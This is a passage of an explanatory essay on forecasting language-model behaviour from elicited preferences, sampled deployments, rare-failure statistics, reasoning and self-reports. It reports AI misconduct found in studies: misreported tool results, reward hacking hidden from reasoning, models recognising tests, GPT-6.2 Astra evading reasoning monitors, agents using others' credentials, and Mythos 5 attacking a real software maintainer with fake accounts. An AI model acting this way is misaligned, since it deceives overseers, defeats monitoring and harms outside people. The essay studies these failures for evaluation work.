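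Under either explanation, the evaluator could predict almost nothing about the quality of an essay from the elicited utilities, even though they predicted 94.4% of one kind of choice. If the models don't care about the outcomes, different utilities govern their work. If they do care but don't believe the promise, she also needed to know their probabilities.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right when a preferred outcome is only a reward for other work, but it is less reassuring when the model has to decide the outcome itself. If a hospital group asked a model to divide medical aid between countries, the model would choose among much the same outcomes as in the original questions, so a bias in its answers to those questions could carry over.

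According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Someone who asks where to donate is asking the model to compare causes, which is close to asking for its preferences. Preferences can make much less difference to a task such as answering factual questions correctly.

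### Three games

The writing tasks left open whether the models believed that their efforts would have any effect. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used games in which the prompt explained how each move would affect the results. They tested three models of similar size, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, in three social dilemmas, meaning situations in which what is best for one player may be bad for the group:

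- In the public goods game, a player can contribute tokens. Each one returns less than a token to the player but increases the two players' total.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them.
- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that can run out.

The other player was a script, and the prompt included the script's rule. Choices in the games also had good or bad effects on the environment, which the prompt listed separately from the money.

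Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values results by the formula

*U* = *m* × [(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q* × |*X* − *Y*| + *vE*,

leaving out a constant that only sets the scale. *X* is the model's own money, *Y* is the other player's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* stand for concern about money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern about money that goes to the other player. They estimated these weights once from the games and once from 15 sets of one-off choices, most of them standard tests that economists and psychologists use on people.

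The two sets of estimates disagreed. In the one-off choices, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5, which means equal weight on both players' money, but in every game *a* was close to 0. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games.

For example, leaving aside inequality and the environment, suppose each token contributed to the public good returns half a token to the contributor and one token to the other player. Contributing a token then leaves the model with 0.5 tokens less and the other player with 1 more. If *a* is 0.5, the value changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 for each unit of *m*, so the model should contribute everything. If *a* is 0, the change is −0.5, so it should contribute nothing.

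Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison using the games' final rounds, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than we would predict from its one-off choices. Poor planning can't explain this, and neither can false beliefs about the other player if the models understood the rule in the prompt. The models seem either to weigh results differently in a game or to be affected by something the formula leaves out.

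Predictions from one game to another were better. The researchers told the models what to value, using 23 different descriptions. In one game, they fitted the weights along with numbers for several habits of choice, such as repeating the previous move, looking only one step ahead, or occasionally choosing at random. They then used all of these numbers, unchanged, to predict moves in another game. Their benchmark was a player that pursues the instructed values almost perfectly.

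The transferred model predicted the right move more often than this benchmark in most comparisons, including every one that involved predicting play in the collective-risk game. It did slightly worse in a few others. An evaluator who had watched a language model play one game could therefore often predict its moves in another better than someone who knew the values in its instructions and assumed it would act on them.

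Someone predicting the models' choices from their instructions could be misled. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it was 0.95 in the one-off choices and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

This success comes from only three games, which had the same kinds of results and the same style of explanation, and none lasted more than five rounds. Abels and colleagues also say they can't be sure that they separated values from habits, so the evaluator can rely on the predictions only if both carry over.

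### Near and far from the measured choice

Elicited utilities predict a model's choices well when those choices resemble the ones used to elicit the utilities, and they become less reliable as the choices become less similar. Zhou and Ackerman's results show this most clearly. The same utilities from the same models predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes but failed to predict the models' writing, so a difference between models can't explain the failure.

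When a model is asked about two outcomes, it sees both and only has to compare them. In a real task, the outcome may appear in one sentence of a long prompt that is mostly about something else, and what the model does also depends on its instructions, its habits and its beliefs about what its actions will achieve. Utilities for outcomes cover only one of these influences. If the others have a larger effect, even perfectly measured utilities will predict the model's behaviour badly.

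Suppose the evaluator asks the travel assistant to choose between thousands of pairs of described trips and fits utilities to its answers. She could be fairly confident about its answers for further pairs in the same format, except for close calls. She could be somewhat less confident about which flight it will book when an employee gives it two to choose from. She would have little reason to expect the utilities to predict how many airlines it will search before it stops, or how carefully it will check the employee's passport details.

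Someone who knows a model's measured preferences can't tell in advance how closely a new task must resemble the original questions for those preferences to predict what the model does. A change of wording that most people would consider trivial altered Llama's attitude to risk by a factor of about 60, but the subjects that models wrote about in their free time predicted which questions they would choose to answer. None of these experiments tested one set of utilities on a series of tasks that differed more and more from the original questions, so we don't know at what point the predictions fail or whether they get worse gradually.

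She also can't assume that more capable models will be easier to predict from their preferences. Both Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable. But the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment already had very consistent preferences, and this consistency didn't help to predict their writing. To find out whether elicited utilities predict the assistant's bookings, she has to have it make some bookings and compare them with the predictions.

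## Predicting from samples of behaviour

The evaluator can estimate how often the travel assistant goes over budget by testing it on a sample of bookings, without knowing what it maximises. Suppose she draws 1,000 requests at random from those employees sent last month, runs them in a copy of the booking system where no money changes hands, and finds that the assistant goes over budget on 20. Her best estimate is that it goes over budget 2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%. If next year's 100,000 requests resemble last month's, she should expect between 1,100 and 2,900 bookings over budget.

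This method attributes no beliefs or goals to the assistant, and it would work equally well on the twitching robot. But it assumes that the test requests are drawn independently from the same mix of requests that the assistant will receive in use, that the assistant responds to a test as it would to any other request, and that the evaluator recognises failures.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the assistant paid no money into a stranger's account in any of the 1,000 bookings. Its rate of doing so could still be above zero. If the chance of such a payment is *p* for each booking, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent bookings is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We look for the *p* at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

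(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. After 1,000 clean bookings the bound is 0.3%, which allows 300 payments to strangers in next year's 100,000 bookings.

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. If the failure rate were at the bound, another 1,000 bookings would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The evaluator would need 300,000 clean tests, three times the number of bookings she is worried about, to bring the bound down to one expected failure next year. If she notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

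### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has used this kind of counting to forecast how its chatbots will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
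2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, have a language model grade every reply, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare.

They studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They excluded some conversations, including those from business accounts and those with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use. They froze the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

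Here are five of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of using a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| States as true what its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
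| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been useful warnings or reassurances. The other two predicted large falls in behaviours that became more common. The last forecast, for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, was the worst, too low by a factor of 21.

### Better than the old tests

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, the score can't directly measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, but a change in the score from one model to the next might show whether a behaviour is becoming more common.

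The two methods could be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

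Part of the gap comes from extremist content, which accounted for three of the older test's six misses. No model failed on any prompt in that category, so the test gave no direction. When we also count the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The simulation also didn't need a separate set of prompts for each kind of failure.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 model-behaviour pairs. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

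### No better than assuming no change

Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted that the simulation would beat this simple rule. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support their prediction (*p* = 0.66).

The simulation did better than last year's figure for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less. This makes sense, since last year's figure is hard to improve on when little has changed. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so she can't choose the better method for each behaviour.

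The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have come out ahead if the average had excluded just one of them, statements that the model's own reasoning rejects. The researchers had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate for this behaviour as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better, and they reported the correction.

Nobody has yet shown that the simulation predicts rates more accurately overall than assuming no change. It is still worth running, because a forecast of no change can never give warning of a change. Such a forecast would have missed the tripling in misreported tool results, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

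### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one, or because the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues added a third measurement after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model redid replies in its own real conversations.

- The gap between these redone replies and GPT-5.4's real replies must come from the simulated environment, because the users' messages are from the same source.
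- The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users and to GPT-5.2's users must come from the change in messages, because the model and the environment are the same.

The largest errors came from the environment rather than the users. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the product's, and have since fixed this.

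Users' messages still mattered. The typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers concluded that forecasts would probably be better if based only on the most recent conversations.

Simulating tools is a harder problem. If the travel assistant searches for flights that last month's assistant never looked up, the old conversation contains no answer from the airline. Running an untested system on the real booking site could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the missing responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the model writing the responses the original conversation, a copy of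 the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, a language model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

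### Outsiders and public conversations

Few evaluators have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They used each of three newer models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more gave the right answer about 64% of the time, slightly better than chance. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. For behaviours such as deceiving the user, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

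An outside evaluator of the travel assistant could try something similar with another company's travel requests. She would learn roughly which failures are common, but her predictions would probably be less accurate if the two companies' staff ask for different things.

### Failures too rare to appear

By September 2026 OpenAI was using simulation for its newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is a useful comparison, but a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

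The bound is looser when nobody knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The 3/*n* rule, which assumes a single failure that is never overlooked, gives a bound of one in 230,000.

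*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a test without failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. The researchers estimate each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that any one answer to it will be a failure. If the failure consists of producing a specific piece of text, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Otherwise, they have the model answer many times and count the failures.

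A small chance of failure per request can add up over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. But the risk often comes mostly from a few requests with unusually high chances of failure, so the researchers forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

They first turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

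ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities so that we can compare them. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

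log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, they set S to 1/*n* and solve, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore raises the score by the same amount.

Suppose the evaluator measures the chance of a payment to a stranger for 1,000 requests to the travel assistant. The tenth riskiest marks roughly the top 1% and the riskiest marks the top 0.1%. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two alone:

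| Share of requests at least this risky | Score | Chance of a payment to a stranger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.77 | 1 in 8.9 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.39 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.69 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

If she ran each of the 1,000 requests once, she would almost certainly see no failure. But she can use the line to predict that next year's 100,000 requests will include one with a 1 in 7 chance of sending money to a stranger.

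### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

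Those margins are wide, and some forecasts missed by much more. On average, the forecasts in the first test were off by a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse and was more dangerous because its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The results were better when the researchers counted any answer with useful instructions, rather than one exact text. The average error was then a factor of about 1.5, although they tested only one model this way, on fewer requests. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the role the model was told to play. As with elicited utilities, though, these answers may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

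The forecast depends on only ten requests, so an unlucky draw can change it a lot. The line may also bend beyond the tested range. Checking a forecast for a billion requests in this way would require running a billion requests. The researchers drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so their results don't cover people who change their requests after seeing what works.

Evaluators can also study rare failures by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future simulations, and cite Angell and colleagues' *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026) among the related work. Suppose that 1% of travel requests involve changing an employee's bank details. The evaluator tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 other requests, and finds five failures in the first group and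 none in the second. She estimates the overall failure rate as 0.01 × 0.005, or one in 20,000. But by the 3/*n* rule, the ordinary requests could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, which is far higher than her estimate. The method gives a tight bound only if she has some other reason to think ordinary requests are safe.

OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes the company's LASER method, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth using in a safety evaluation.

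### Systems that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the system treats a test like real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising or saying that it is in a test, can make this assumption false. Suppose the travel assistant recognises 90% of the evaluator's test requests and always behaves well when it does. Only 100 of her 1,000 clean bookings are then evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, she has no upper bound, and running more tests of the same kind won't give her one.

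Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, outside the story the task presents.

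| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classes the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

On each measure, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. This strongly supports replaying real conversations, because real employees' requests have few of the features that reveal a test. The first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. While working, the model may not be thinking about whether it is being tested.

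### Better or worse behaviour in tests

People usually fear that a system will behave better in tests than in use, and there is some evidence for this. According to Transformer's September 2025 news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and found that it misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

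But a model can also do worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings when acting as coding agents, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

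This seems to be because the models often misjudged what the researchers were testing. When they correctly reasoned that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a genuine warning then looked like a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right purpose substantially raised their success rate and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered it.

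This makes it hard to correct a test result for awareness of being tested, because the evaluator doesn't know which way to adjust it. The travel assistant may book a cheaper flight than usual if it thinks a request is a test of thrift, but spend more if it thinks the request is a test of helpfulness. The ranking of models may be more reliable than the measured rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, notes that the models with higher scores in the test also tended to do better in real use. This is modest reassurance, because there were only six models and the tests only roughly matched the real cases.

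### Newer models and simulated tools

The encouraging measurements of simulated deployment come from GPT-5.2, and later models show more awareness of being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found so much evaluation awareness that it did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that without a change of course, future versions will always be aware of tests. That goes beyond what OpenAI found, but the trend is clearly in that direction.

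Deployment simulation replays real conversations, but OpenAI says in its December post that the method has this problem too, because a simulated tool may give inconsistent responses. If a flight was full a minute ago and now has seats, the travel assistant might infer that the booking site isn't real. As models improve, they may recognise simulations that earlier models took for real use.

The grading may also become less reliable. Several of the 20 behaviours count as misbehaviour only because the model's reasoning shows that it knew better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The measured rate of such a behaviour could therefore fall even if the behaviour stayed just as common.

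### Inputs that nobody has sampled

Of the five things an evaluator might want to predict, frequencies are best suited to sampling. She can also estimate the probability of each output for a given request by running that request many times. She can get an exact output in advance only if she has the exact request and the system involves no randomness, and she then observes the assistant's answer rather than working it out. She can count end results, such as on-time arrivals, if her simulation reproduces what airlines and clients do.

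Sampling can't show that a system will never produce a given output. However many clean tests a tester runs, she can conclude only that a failure is rarer than some rate. A single failure, however, proves that the behaviour is possible. OpenAI searches for failures by having AI agents modify tasks repeatedly until a model misbehaves, and the agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. But as Jones and colleagues point out, this kind of search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by testing the wrong cases, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur.

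A rate estimated from a sample applies to the mix of inputs in that sample, and the mix changes. Suppose the evaluator tests the assistant on 10,000 of last month's requests and finds no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. Next month the company lets the assistant pay hotel deposits, and 5% of the new requests involve one. Her sample contains no such requests, so it can't rule out that the assistant mishandles all of them, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises to about 5%.

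She might hope that the assistant will treat deposits much as it treats fares. That is often a sensible guess about how the system generalises, but the counts alone don't support it. Williams and colleagues likewise don't take their own forecasts as evidence about models that gain major new abilities to act. Their four models followed one another within eight months and did similar work for similar users.

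A new system can also change what people ask of it. If the assistant proves good at simple trips, employees may start giving it complicated ones, which were rare in the old conversations because the previous assistant handled them badly. Deployment simulation misses most of this change because it replaces only one reply at a time and keeps everything the user had written to the old model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those conversations still began with requests people had sent to an earlier model.

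The evaluator could release the assistant to a few employees first and sample their requests. This would give her a more up-to-date mix of requests, but some failures would affect real people. She would still have no sample of requests that nobody has yet made. The formal limits on predicting a competent system in a changed setting apply to those requests too, so she needs other evidence, such as a forecaster trained on the model's reasoning.

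## Predicting from reasoning, self-reports, internal states and training

The evaluator may have more evidence than a record of bookings. Language models now usually write out reasoning before they answer, and they can answer questions about themselves. Someone with access to the model's files can also inspect the numbers inside it or find out how its developer trained it. Researchers have tried to predict behaviour from each of these four sources, none of which requires a full list of the system's probabilities and utilities.

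### Training a forecaster on reasoning

Suppose the travel assistant has written two pages of reasoning about a trip and booked the cheap flight. The evaluator wants to know whether it would book the same flight if it received the request again, and which sentences in the request led to that choice. She could run the request ten more times, and then ten times with each sentence removed in turn, but doing this for every request would take far too many runs.

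Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, paid this cost once and used the results to train a second model, which they call a behaviour forecaster. It takes the record of a single run, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts two things:

- Rerun consistency is the chance that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. If seven of ten runs book the cheap flight, the correct figure for each of those seven is 6/9, because six of the other nine runs agree with it.
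- Counterfactual sensitivity measures how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. If the assistant books the cheap flight in all ten runs, but in only two of ten when the sentence "the client can start late" is missing, that sentence scores (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8.

They mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and gave it Wikipedia claims to check, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. They also asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to read the same records and make the same forecasts. The scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if a forecast puts all the cases in the right order and around 0 if its order is no better than random.

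| Source of the forecast | Which parts of the prompt matter | Whether the answer will recur |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| OLMo, asked about its own run | 0.226 | 0.159 |

The forecaster was only slightly better than the large models at finding the parts that mattered, but much better at predicting whether the answer would recur. Its advantage in predicting recurrence varied a lot by subject. On logic puzzles it scored 0.627 and Opus scored 0.069, while on Wikipedia claims Opus scored slightly higher, at 0.607 to the forecaster's 0.580. On the mathematical problems the forecaster scored only 0.140. With a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, it beat both large models by wider margins on both tasks.

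Levy and colleagues estimate that each forecast, a single pass through a fairly small network, needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that the large readers used. Training a forecaster took under 24 hours on four graphics processors, but producing the training examples took more work. The prompts in the test for counterfactual sensitivity had about 58 usable parts each, and each part required ten runs. If the other prompts were similar, the 5,628 prompts for this task needed more than three million runs. An evaluator would have to repeat this work for a different model.

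### What the forecaster needed

Levy and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what it depended on. The full method scored very slightly lower in this comparison because they chose the saved copy of the forecaster differently.

| Version of the forecaster | Which parts matter | Whether the answer will recur |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Doesn't see the reasoning | 0.714 | 0.316 |
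| Starts from random numbers, not a copy of OLMo | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Keeps the copy of OLMo fixed and trains only a small add-on | 0.245 | 0.475 |

The forecaster had to start as a copy of the model it was predicting, and training had to change the whole copy. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning hurts both tasks substantially, but their figures support this only for predicting whether the answer will recur. The forecaster could find the important parts of the prompt almost as well from the prompt and answer alone.

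The forecaster also needed examples of the kind of problem it would face. When they trained it on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, its scores for predicting whether an answer would recur were 0.242, 0.005 and 0.118. Brief training on the new subject raised them to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. An evaluator who had trained a forecaster on flight bookings therefore couldn't rely on it when the assistant began paying hotel deposits. She would first have to collect labelled runs involving deposits, much as she would need new samples to estimate a failure rate.

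### Reading the reasoning

A much simpler method is to read the model's written reasoning and take it at face value, but that reasoning can omit things that affect the model's answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading it has been an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but that changes in training or scale could make it less effective.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Someone who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed why the model gave its answer, and would have wrongly predicted that it would give the same answer without the hint.

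Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still be useful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions can make a monitor less accurate. The UK government's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work on a simulated security task. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the difference. The reasoning may have supplied a plausible excuse for each action. Models from the same family may also have similar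 blind spots, which the institute regards as a risk. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

### When training changes what the model writes

Training can also break the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut the designers didn't intend) also affected the model's written reasoning.

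Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An evaluator who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

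In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning itself caused the decline.

A trained forecaster might do better here, because it learns from what the model went on to do and doesn't depend on the reasoning being honest. But a forecaster trained on records from early in such a run would have learned a connection between the model's reasoning and its actions that later weakened. It would need new examples, and nobody could tell that from the reasoning alone.

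### Asking the system about itself

The evaluator could ask the assistant what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised a test of whether a model's answer to such a question draws on information that an outsider lacks. They asked a model to predict its response to an imagined prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the option with short-term or long-term benefits. They then gave it the prompt separately and compared its actual response with its prediction.

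"Looking Inward" trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of examples. If the first model does better on new prompts, it must be using information that the examples don't contain. Llama 3 (70B) predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, did so only 31.8% of the time when predicting Llama's. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. But the method worked only on simple tasks, and failed on questions about longer outputs, such as features of a whole story.

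Models can also describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices that never used words like "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. An evaluator might therefore learn something by asking the travel assistant about its attitude to tight connections, though a prediction about a particular flight would be more useful to her.

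Levy and colleagues found that even when OLMo was given its own reasoning, its forecasts of its own behaviour were much worse than those of GPT-5.4 or Opus. OLMo is a small model and, unlike the models in the 2024 experiment, was not trained to predict itself. Evidently, a model that has generated an answer can't necessarily predict whether it would generate the same answer again.

### An attack that the model called harmful

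All of these tests involved short tasks. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet. In nine of the 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

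Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Would it have stopped if it had known that they were real? Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then did one of two things:

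- They let the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns, while another program imitated the internet.
- They asked the model about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

When the researchers added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces added. It usually stopped only when they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

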